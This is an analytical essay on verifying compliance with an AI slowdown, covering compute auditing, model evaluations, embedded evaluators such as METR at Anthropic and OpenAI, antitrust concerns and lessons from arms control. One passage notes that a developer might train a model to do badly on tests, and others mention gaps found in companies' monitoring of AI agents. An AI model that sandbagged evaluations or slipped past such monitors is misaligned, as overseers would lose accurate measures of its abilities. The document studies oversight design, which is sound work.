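The number of samples an auditor needs depends on how small a violation the auditor needs to find, and hardly at all on the total number of records. Three hundred samples work as well for 17 billion requests a day, Cankaya's figure for 200,000 chips, as for a million. If false records are in proportion to the chips behind them, 1% of the records corresponds to 2,000 of those chips, roughly where Baker and colleagues' definition of large-scale use begins. Finding a violation a tenth of that size with the same confidence takes 3,000 samples.

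The formula assumes that re-running a false record always exposes it. If half the false records passed the check, the chance of detection with 300 samples would fall from 95% to 78%. Detection also takes time, since an auditor who checks ten records a day needs a month to reach 300.

That is still a very high monitoring intensity. If a violation made 1% of records false, 300 perfect checks a month would find three false records a month on average, more than 90 times the rate that deters a breakout in Gan's baseline example. But sampling cannot detect undeclared sites, because a data centre without a tap sends the auditor no hashes. Cankaya and colleagues explicitly exclude such sites from their design.

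The gateway also suits customer-facing services better than training. Cankaya and colleagues developed it for those services, where most of what leaves the data centre is text. Training moves far more data between chips, so monitors would have to enclose a whole training cluster or tap much faster internal cables, and engineers are still studying how to do that. This is a serious gap for an agreement that caps training runs. Because the gateway records only what crosses the boundary, monitors would also need compute accounting to check what happens inside it.

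Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that the result of a computation is correct without revealing the data behind it, might eventually replace the sealed facility. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one chip to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, 300 proofs would take 67 chip-hours, which is a manageable amount of computing. But proofs for larger models take longer, and nobody has yet worked out how to reproduce the chips' exact rounding in a proof.

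### Models and their evaluations

A re-run can establish which model did the work, but monitors may have to test the model to find out whether the rules allow it. If the operator commits to a hash of the model's weights, monitors can check that they are testing the model that runs in the data centre and not a weaker substitute.

With confidential computing, monitors could test a secret model on secret questions, and both sides would learn only the score. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has used the technique in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software. Harack and colleagues suggest that rival states could also jointly build and guard a neutral data centre and run such tests there.

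Test results tend to come late, because monitors cannot test a model before it exists. To get them earlier, Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring tests at regular intervals during training and using chips that stop the run if the model exceeds an agreed score. This would work only on chips with the necessary hardware.

Even a genuine test score can mislead. A developer might train its model to do badly on tests, and Petrie and colleagues call guarding against this a very difficult open problem. Tests also measure only the abilities that someone thought to test, and nobody can test a model without knowing it exists. Monitors can check a cap on training compute without testing the model, which avoids some of these difficulties. But because the cap doesn't measure what the model can do, it is only a rough guide to how dangerous the model is.

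### The people who do the work

Many people work on a frontier model, and some of them would know about a violation. In the developers' technical papers, Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. These lists probably omit others who might notice a violation, such as the staff who build and maintain the data centres.

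If each person who knew about a breakout independently had a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 94% with 287 such people and 18% with 20. Assuming independence likely overstates these chances, because a state that can frighten one employee into silence can probably frighten most of them.

A whistleblower programme lets employees report violations to monitors in confidence, and regular meetings in person would make it harder for a government to keep employees away from the monitors. Inconsistent answers in interviews may expose a violation even if nobody intends to reveal it. Intelligence agencies can recruit sources or intercept messages without the other state's consent. These methods all need limits to protect researchers from general surveillance.

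Evidence from people is especially valuable because it can reveal undeclared sites, where taps and meters are no help. However, a warning might come before a breakout starts or long after it has succeeded, and other governments may find it hard to confirm. Such evidence is least likely to reveal a violation by a small, carefully vetted team, and such a team can do more as AI takes over more of the engineering.

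### Six approaches and what redundancy buys

Baker and colleagues combine most of these methods into six largely independent approaches. In principle, a full version of any one could be enough to answer all four questions.

| Approach | Evidence | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of the chips' own work | Rivals may not trust the chips or their makers |
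| Network taps | Data that chips and servers exchange | The most complete version needs redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Power draw and similar measurements, with re-runs of declared work | Limited precision and unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Answers from staff | Some people lie well |
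| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted messages and hacking | Hard for third parties to verify |

Taps and sensors cannot find hidden chips, so Baker and colleagues pair them with other measures, such as tracking chips from the factory or sealing servers so that they run only permitted work.

If each of the six approaches independently had a 30% chance of catching a particular violation, together they would have an 88% chance of catching it. One approach alone would fall just short of the 32% chance of detection that deters a breakout in Gan's example. The approaches also protect one another, because tampering with a chip or a sensor usually takes several people, any of whom might report it or accidentally reveal something in an interview.

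The real benefit is probably smaller, because some approaches could fail for the same reason. A government that let only a few loyal people know about a violation could defeat whistleblowing, interviews and much of human intelligence at once. If those three approaches succeeded or failed together, the combined chance in the example would fall from 88% to 76%. A regime whose technical approaches covered only declared sites would have to rely on people and intelligence to detect a covert project.

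### What could start now and what needs research

In mid-2025, Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify compliance with rules about the computations in data centres, but probably could after five years of serious effort. Some components of a verification system are much closer to ready than others.

| Method | Readiness or time needed |
| --- | --- |
| Registers, chip counts and cameras | Feasible now with access to the sites, according to Scher and Thiergart |
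| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Little preparation, according to Baker and colleagues |
| Demonstration of the traffic gateway | A small team for a few months, according to Cankaya and colleagues |
| Devices outside the AI chips | Perhaps as little as several months, according to Harack and colleagues |
| Sealed enclosures for existing chips, to prove their location | One to two years of development and a year of production and fitting, according to Scher and Thiergart |
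| New mechanisms inside AI chips | Several years, according to Harack and colleagues |

These estimates count from the start of a serious effort, and Baker and colleagues found that most of the problems they listed were receiving little or no work in early 2025. The estimate of several months for separate devices looks optimistic for a complete system. Precise monitoring might need a sensor or tap for every AI chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. Experts would also need time to try to break the system before rivals could rely on it. In April 2026, Cankaya and colleagues had a design and a software simulation of their gateway but no working device. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found that experts' estimates for verification hardware between rival states ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

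Governments might not have to wait for missing technology, because inspectors can often stand in for it. Scher and Thiergart make this point about physical access to data centres, and Choussat and Khoja (2026) apply it to whole companies in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*. They would put American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's leading AI developers, with read-only access to code, work logs, internal messages and records of chip use. The inspectors could question staff and use AI systems to search the logs for possible violations. Companies already keep most of these records for their own purposes.

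Inspectors with this much access could check compliance with rules that can't be verified with power meters, such as a limit on how long AI systems may work without human supervision. The argument seems right for declared projects, provided that both governments would let inspectors see their companies' secrets. The inspectors would depend partly on the companies' own records, but they could compare those records with the hardware and with what employees told them.

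The argument is less convincing for undeclared projects, since inspectors can enter only the places they know about. Choussat and Khoja would compare chip makers' production and sales records with the declared compute, and use satellite images and electricity data as an extra precaution. That work could also start now, but it would have to cover the chips sold before any agreement existed. In the earlier example, accounts that were 2% short left 100,000 chips unexplained, and inspectors at the declared companies could not tell where those chips were.

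## Monitors inside AI companies

Outside evaluators already work inside two leading American developers, though with less access than Choussat and Khoja would give their inspectors. In March 2026, an employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, spent three weeks testing the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer, meaning one in which outsiders get access to internal systems, staff and documents much as employees do.

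In his September essay calling for a slower pace, Amodei described embedded evaluators as "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments" and promised to host them at Anthropic. Sam Altman soon made a similar promise for OpenAI. So far, the evaluators have mostly examined how safely each company trains and uses its own models. The companies have not agreed on a shared limit for the evaluators to check.

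### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. According to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), the six evaluators have company computers, a workspace and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. METR publishes its own conclusions, and Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic cannot veto them. But Anthropic can require METR to remove some sensitive information, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) noted.

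METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, published three weeks later, illustrates how this works. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reported that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on the question from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

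METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions about risk freely. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence and which conclusions depended on it.

Anthropic's reason for the redaction is fair, since detailed evidence of capability can make a close race more dangerous. But the redaction leaves competitors dependent on METR's judgment. Redaction would probably weaken a finding about compliance less than an estimate of research speed, because the estimate draws on many more of a company's valuable secrets.

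METR has also shown some willingness to disagree with its host. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 113 days after that date. That is a reasonable time for a careful review, but it would take up almost all of a four-month response window.

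*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and keeps any authority it has only as long as Anthropic allows. METR acknowledges that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, it takes no payment for its assessments, but companies provide access and free use of their models. An evaluator that depends on a company for access has some reason to avoid a serious conflict with it, even if the company doesn't pay it.

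These objections seem right about METR's authority, but its findings can still be useful. A rival deciding whether to keep restraining itself needs honest reports from METR more than it needs METR to have power over Anthropic. However, Anthropic could ask METR to leave just when there was something to report. Others would then at least know that METR had left, provided that METR was free to announce it.

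### The four assessors at OpenAI

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Their terms differ from one another and from METR's terms at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's risk team | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected safety tests and related records |
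| Publication | METR's own assessments, with no company veto | Two public reports | One public report, but no results on models that OpenAI has not released |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require some | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |
| How it ends | Meant to be ongoing, but Anthropic can withdraw access | After four months | After six weeks, with a fuller assessment intended for early 2027 |

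METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks well. METR's earlier tests found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring. Goodfire studies the inner workings of models, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It could well make OpenAI's models safer, but a competitor would learn little from it about OpenAI's conduct.

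The rules on talking to employees matter because staff may be the only people who know about a hidden project. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo about a training run that OpenAI has not disclosed. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

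NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This rule would discourage most whistleblowers. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

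In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce said its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the individual evaluators and decides on any request for further access. Transluce can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report.

By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were disagreeing in public. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quoted Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI interpreted the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reported that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation.

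Whoever is right, the dispute became public within three weeks of the announcement. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treated the right to explain such limits publicly as essential to the deal, and Transluce will also report which of its requests OpenAI declined. These rights are useful because a refusal is itself evidence, as it was when railcars left Votkinsk unscanned.

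OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). The delay is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but it would give the violator extra time if the finding were a breakout.

### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with Trump on 29 September, brings in more developers. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the companies have to choose auditors before they know the standards.

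The inclusion of Google and Meta matters because a limit that covered only Anthropic and OpenAI would leave out strong competitors. But the accord may not require much. Anthropic describes the pledge as a commitment to partner with external auditors or evaluators, which guarantees neither a particular level of access nor a right to publish without redaction. OpenAI presented its November pilots as fulfilling its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible but argues that the pilots fall well short of what Altman had promised. If the pilots satisfy the accord, a company can comply by hosting short visits and deciding what the visitors see. The commitments are also voluntary, so a company can withdraw from them.

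### Whether a rival could rely on any of this

Monitoring coordinates rivals only if a finding reaches them, concerns a rule they share and triggers a response. Anthropic, for example, has delayed its next frontier pretraining run (the first and largest stage of training a new model) until at least January 2027, according to EconoTimes. METR's staff seem well placed to confirm that Anthropic keeps to the delay, and they could say so publicly without revealing any secrets. That would meet the first condition, but unless OpenAI has promised a matching delay, it has no obligation to respond and might even see a chance to get ahead.

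| Arrangement | Does a finding reach rivals? | Does it concern a shared rule? | Does it trigger a response? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Conclusions do, but much of the evidence may not | No, mainly Anthropic's own safety practices | None agreed |
| Assessors at OpenAI | In part | No, mainly OpenAI's own safety practices | None agreed |
| Auditors under the accord | Not guaranteed | The companies share a duty to hire auditors, not a limit on development | None binding |
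| Government evaluators in the draft SAFE AI Act | The government learns directly | Yes, if the government sets a limit | The government could act against the violator |

No current arrangement passes all three parts of the test, but the existing ones make it easier to build one that would, because evaluators are learning how to investigate a developer from the inside and companies are getting used to having them there. Charnock and colleagues suggest that later assessments could check compliance with pacing commitments.

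Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and redaction only of sensitive information. This is a good design for judging how a company manages risk, but quarterly reports are too slow for catching a breakout, especially since drafting and redaction add further delay. They would have evaluators take serious concerns to the company's board and, as the practice matures, to a government body if other mechanisms fail. For a shared limit, the companies would also need to agree that evaluators promptly tell every participant about any violation they confirm.

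The same evaluator could work at several rival companies. METR tried something similar for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which four competing companies gave it access to their most capable internal models. Each company received a private report and approved what METR could disclose about it. METR avoided comparing the companies, and any of them could withdraw without public notice. Those terms probably helped persuade competitors to take part, but a coordination regime could not allow unannounced withdrawals. If METR issued a monthly statement that every participant had kept to a cap, it would need to immediately name any participant that withdrew.

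An Illinois law, SB 315, already requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with the law. Since each company writes its own framework, the auditors won't all check the same limits. Annual audits are also easy to evade because of the long gaps between them.

### Evaluators who work for the government

Members of Congress have proposed three major bills with stronger powers, none of which was law by 4 December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) reported that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. That could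 come too late to stop a breakout, because a company could use a forbidden model for its own research without releasing it.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would regulate AI development itself by placing government evaluators inside the companies and letting the government limit how fast capabilities grow. The companies would share this limit, and the evaluators could report violations to someone with the power to respond.

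With government enforcement, OpenAI would only need to expect that the government would find a violation by Anthropic and stop it. OpenAI would not have to read METR's evidence about Anthropic and decide whether to start racing again. The government's response would also be more credible than a competitor's, because stopping one company does far less harm than restarting a race between all of them.

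Much would depend on the regulator. A government that wanted to stay ahead of China might overlook a violation by its best developer, and competitors who expected this would have little reason to hold back. American evaluators who reported to their own government would also do little to reassure China.

Another weakness is that most of the draft's measures would not start until 18 months after it became law. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in mid-2028. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have predicted that AI research will be automated that year.

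### Why a shared slowdown can look like a cartel

Without such a law, companies that agreed on a limit among themselves could violate antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially strict about agreements to restrict output. A promise to delay better models can look like such an agreement, because customers would get a worse product than competition would have given them.

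AI developers who coordinate for safety reasons may still violate antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected an association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. AI developers could argue that AI poses a far greater danger, but they would be taking a considerable legal risk.

Monitoring makes an agreement between AI developers more like a cartel. An AI inspectorate that reported each developer's training compute would discourage cheating in much the same way as the lysine cartel's monthly output figures did. A court would therefore have to look at what the companies were restricting and on whose authority.

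The Associated Press (September 2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, reported that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies on 18 September, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. The case looks hard to win on the public statements alone, because competitors may lawfully hold the same opinion, and even act alike, if each decides for itself. A signed agreement with inspectors and a common cap would give such plaintiffs the evidence of coordination they need.

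Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Both positions make sense because they apply to different activities. A company can invite METR in on its own, but without a waiver it would risk violating antitrust law by negotiating a joint limit on training with its competitors.

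Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators, according to its *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026). Guidance could clarify that companies may share evidence of dangerous behaviour in their models. But it would not bind private plaintiffs such as the subscribers, so it would offer limited protection to companies that agreed to slow down together. A limit imposed by Congress would be much safer, because each company would be obeying the law rather than an agreement with its competitors.

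In the meantime, an independent evaluator could tell the companies whether each had followed an agreed safety practice without revealing their prices, launch dates or research plans. Redacting these details can reduce the legal risk as well as protect trade secrets.

### What bank examiners suggest

Amodei's essay compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Supervision seems to make banks more careful. *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) studied American savings and loan institutions after a regional supervisory office moved from Little Rock to Dallas in 1983. Many of the office's staff did not move, so the institutions in its district suddenly received less supervision for reasons unrelated to their own condition. They took more risks and grew faster than similar institutions elsewhere,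 and their failures cost more.

This is fairly good evidence because the change was close to an accident, but it concerns supervisors with legal powers. It doesn't show what would happen if a bank could choose its examiners, decide which records they saw and send them home, which is closer to the position of the AI evaluators.

An examiner's employer also appears to affect the result. State and federal examiners take turns examining some American banks on a fixed schedule. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014) found in *Inconsistent Regulators* that federal examiners lowered these banks' ratings about twice as often as state examiners. Because the schedule determined who examined each bank and when, differences between the banks are unlikely to explain the gap.

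Examiners who stay at one bank for a long time may come to see things its way, a problem known as regulatory capture. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York kept teams of examiners at the largest banks, and after the 2008 financial crisis it asked David Beim of Columbia University to review its supervision. In 2009, he reported that the New York Fed's staff described too much deference to the banks and a reluctance to speak up. His evidence came from interviews and cannot show how much of the deference came from working inside the banks.

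AI evaluators may be more exposed to capture than bank examiners, since they come from a small field in which many people know one another and may later want jobs at the companies they assess. Cooling-off periods before an evaluator can join a company would help. So would regular rotation, though each new evaluator would need time to understand the developer's systems. METR's team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying just the speed of its research.

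## What being watched costs the parties

Anthropic can choose which outsiders to let in and can restrict some of what they publish. A state that signed an agreement with a rival would have much less choice, and the inspectors in its data centres might report to a government that could one day attack it. Evidence good enough to prove compliance may also expose secrets or military targets. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) call this the transparency–security trade-off and argue that it is the main reason rivals fail to agree on arms control, even though an arms race leaves both sides worse off.

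### The least and the most a rival may see

In their model, one state could arm in secret and another watches it. The watcher needs a good enough chance of detecting cheating to make it unattractive, which sets a minimum level of observation. But what the watcher learns may also help it in a war or an arms race. Beyond a certain level of observation, it would gain more by abandoning the agreement and using what it knows than by keeping to it. The watched state anticipates this and refuses to allow that much observation, which sets a maximum. An agreement is possible only if the minimum does not exceed the maximum.

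Gan's payoffs can illustrate this, leaving aside the cost of running the monitoring. Cooperation was worth 2.5 to each country and a contested race 1.0, and deterrence required a 32% chance of timely discovery. Suppose satellites and spies alone give the watcher a 12% chance, inspectors supply the rest, and each percentage point they add exposes secrets that would make a race worth 0.05 more to the watcher. The watcher will keep the agreement until those secrets are worth 1.5, the difference between the two payoffs. That happens after inspectors add 30 points, bringing the chance of discovery to 42%, so any level from 32% to 42% would work.

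If each point exposed twice as much, the maximum would be 27%. That is below the minimum, so no number of inspectors would suit both sides. Better satellites could still make an agreement possible. If they gave a 17% chance without any inspectors, the maximum would rise to 32%, which is just enough.

If monitoring exposed nothing useful to a rival, there would be no limit on how much of it a party could accept. Coe and Vaynman show that an agreement would then always be possible with imperfect monitoring, however tempting a breakout was.

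Rivals can sometimes verify a limit without inspections. The great powers limited their battleships in the 1920s without inspections, because shipyards built these ships in the open over several years and spies could easily count them. The same governments failed to limit armies and air forces. A civilian aircraft factory could switch to bombers, so only inspectors could have verified a limit, and Britain did not want them. It feared that they would discover how few weapons it had, and that France would then stop believing British promises of protection. An AI developer that was further behind than its rivals believed would have a similar reason to keep inspectors out.

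### How the INF Treaty became possible

In the first round of talks on intermediate-range missiles, from 1980 to 1983, the United States asked for inspections "anytime, anywhere". Soviet leaders refused because they thought the Americans would use them to study weapons that the treaty permitted. American officials eventually concluded that they could not accept their own proposal either, since Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and radar. The CIA recommended no inspections.

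In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the Americans proposed access to only one production plant, with a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. Both sides understood that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations. In the model's terms, the negotiators accepted a level of observation closer to the minimum and found a way to raise the maximum.

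According to Coe and Vaynman, Soviet leaders also came to value their secrets less when they decided that their generals were resisting inspections mostly to conceal waste and incompetence. AI companies and defence ministries may have similar motives for calling everything sensitive, so a government should not simply accept their estimates of what an inspection would expose.

### Inspectors and spies in Iraq

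After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes and created a commission, UNSCOM, to help check that it did. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme before the war. It then concealed most of its biological weapons programme for years, until the defection of Saddam Hussein's son-in-law led to its discovery. The minimum amount of monitoring needed was very high because satellites and spies had already missed so much.

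Saddam could accept very little monitoring, because the United States was trying to help his domestic opponents overthrow him. The CIA penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam, so questioning its staff about the weapons would also have revealed a good deal about his security. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved sites like these, and in captured recordings Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

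Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but planned to resume them once sanctions ended. American officials took its obstruction as a sign that it was still hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

Coe and Vaynman, who draw heavily on research by Gregory Koblentz, conclude that there would have been no war without the trade-off. That seems too strong, because Washington was already working to remove Saddam and might have continued even after a clean inspection. Their narrower finding, that a state with no forbidden weapons may still have good reasons to obstruct inspectors, is much better supported.

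A refusal to allow an inspection is harder to interpret when the site houses military secrets, because an honest party may refuse in order to protect them. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival is cheating, and that a cheater would always refuse an inspection. If an honest rival would refuse only 5% of the time, a refusal raises the estimated chance of cheating to 69%. If the site houses military secrets and an honest rival would refuse 80% of the time, a refusal raises it only to 12%. Negotiators therefore have a reason to settle which rooms are off limits before anyone asks to enter them.

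### What AI monitors might learn

The severity of the trade-off depends on how closely monitors have to look and what other secrets are in the same place, and it differs for each kind of secret a data centre holds.

| Secret | What a rival could do with it | Would monitors need it to check a cap on training compute? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model weights | Run the model or train it further | Not directly, if a sealed facility does the checking |
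| Training methods | Catch up faster | They need the amount of compute, but few other details |
| Customers' data | Spy on people and companies | Only if the check re-runs customers' requests |
| Military workloads | Learn about plans and capabilities | They need to rule out forbidden training on the same chips |
| Locations of data centres | Choose targets for an attack | Yes, although satellites can already find the largest ones |

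Model weights are unusually dangerous to expose because an inspector who copied them would have the model itself, whereas a Soviet inspector who studied an American missile could take home only information about it.

Leaked training methods could move both thresholds in the wrong direction. If a follower's inspectors passed on the leader's methods, the follower would catch up sooner, which would shrink the response window. The leader would then need more intensive monitoring but would also have better reasons to allow less.

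Some limits are easier to check discreetly than others. In a draft agreement for MIRI, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that a coalition led by the United States and China restrict both the scale of AI training and dangerous AI research. Monitors could check much of the restriction on training by counting chips and measuring power. To check the restriction on research, they would probably need to know what researchers were working on, which is among a developer's most valuable secrets. The thresholds could therefore cross for one part of an agreement and not for the other.

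Military work is harder to deal with. Exempting military data centres from a treaty would give a cheater an obvious place to put a covert project. Harack and colleagues assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret purposes and that a treaty may have to cover even those uses. They recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, which would be much cheaper to do before building a data centre than afterwards.

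### The quarrel over chip tracking

China has already objected to one form of monitoring hardware. In May 2025, members of the US Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would try to prevent smuggling to China by requiring a way to verify the location of advanced AI chips sold abroad. On 31 July, China's internet regulator announced that it had summoned Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, over alleged back doors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. A back door is a hidden way to access or control a device. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for chip tracking, as well as claims that Nvidia could already locate its chips and shut them down remotely. It published no technical evidence, and Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors.

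Beijing had a commercial interest in promoting Chinese chips, so its accusation is weak evidence about the H20. But the worry is reasonable, because a buyer can't easily verify that a chip that reports its location does nothing else at a foreign government's request. The tracking would also benefit only Washington, which could use it to enforce its export controls, while Beijing would learn nothing about what American developers were doing.

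The American chip industry raised a different objection. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relayed an interview in which Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the act, said Nvidia's representatives had told him they could do the tracking. They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. If Foster is right, tracking would work, but China may still not accept it.

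The act might not lead to continuous monitoring. The version that a House committee passed in March would let the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including signals that establish a chip's location and periodic audits at the buyer's site. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill does not require these audits to be unannounced. The department would have up to a year after the act became law to impose the requirement.

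In November, Congress was still negotiating whether to include the act in its annual defence bill. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report on 8 December that the House bill now included it and that Congress was on track to pass the new controls within days.

If this becomes law, it may advance verification technology by giving engineers experience with locating chips at scale. But it may also make Chinese officials suspicious of the technology, because they would first encounter it as a means of enforcing American export controls. An agreement that relied on the same devices would have to overcome that suspicion, probably by using them in American data centres as well.

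### Ways to prove compliance without showing everything

The sealed facilities described earlier are meant to raise the maximum by re-running a sample of a data centre's work and releasing only the result. Lawfare suggests using such privacy-preserving computation to check an AI treaty between the United States and China. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, Dong points to similar cryptographic proofs as a way for outsiders to check AI developers. A Chinese scholar's support for this is encouraging, but it is not evidence of what the Chinese government would accept.

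A facility that releases only a pass or a fail leaks very little information. At 300 checks a month and one bit per result, someone who rigged every result to smuggle out a model would need more than two billion years to copy a trillion one-byte weights. But one bit can still be valuable if the auditor chooses the question, such as whether a batch of work mentioned a particular submarine. The parties would therefore have to agree on the tests in advance and inspect the code that runs them.

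The parties would also have to trust the equipment. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, consider verification a suitable subject for joint research by rivals, but warn that jointly developed infrastructure could contain back doors. Building a device together lets each side inspect it, but also gives each side a chance to tamper with it. This favours simple devices that each side can take apart, and random selection of the units to be destroyed in testing.

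Under a third approach, managed access, inspectors may enter but the host can conceal what they do not need to see. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, lets a host cover sensitive equipment, remove papers and log off computers during a surprise inspection, as long as it makes every reasonable effort to demonstrate compliance in another way. In a data centre, logging off the computers would hide the computations inspectors had come to check, so managed access is better suited to counting chips and examining cables.

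Negotiators can also reduce how much anyone has to prove. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* suggests that the parties agree on exactly which claims monitors may check and withhold everything else, including weights, training data, customers' data and unrelated details of their infrastructure. A claim that no training run exceeded a compute cap would be narrow enough, but a cheater could still do harmful things that the claim does not cover, such as improving its algorithms within the cap.

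Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, would lower the minimum instead. Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, argues that perfect verification is impossible and that the aim should be to make cheating detectable and damaging enough to the cheater that complying is the better choice. This fits both Gan's argument and Coe and Vaynman's. But governments that wanted protection against a rival they had misjudged would demand more evidence, which would make the two thresholds more likely to cross.

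Coe and Vaynman also suggest a neutral inspectorate that would report only whether each party had complied. Both sides would have to believe that nobody had infiltrated it, and Iraq had good reason to doubt this about UNSCOM.

### What both sides might accept

Chinese and Western researchers considered these problems together in the November 2026 paper by Shih and colleagues. They describe three complementary approaches, based on oversight, technical proofs and infrastructure. They write that the methods vary in maturity, and that finding practical arrangements acceptable to both sides will take more research, testing and discussion with officials and industry. Their list of options is still useful because researchers from both sides agreed on it, so neither government can dismiss it as purely the other's proposal.

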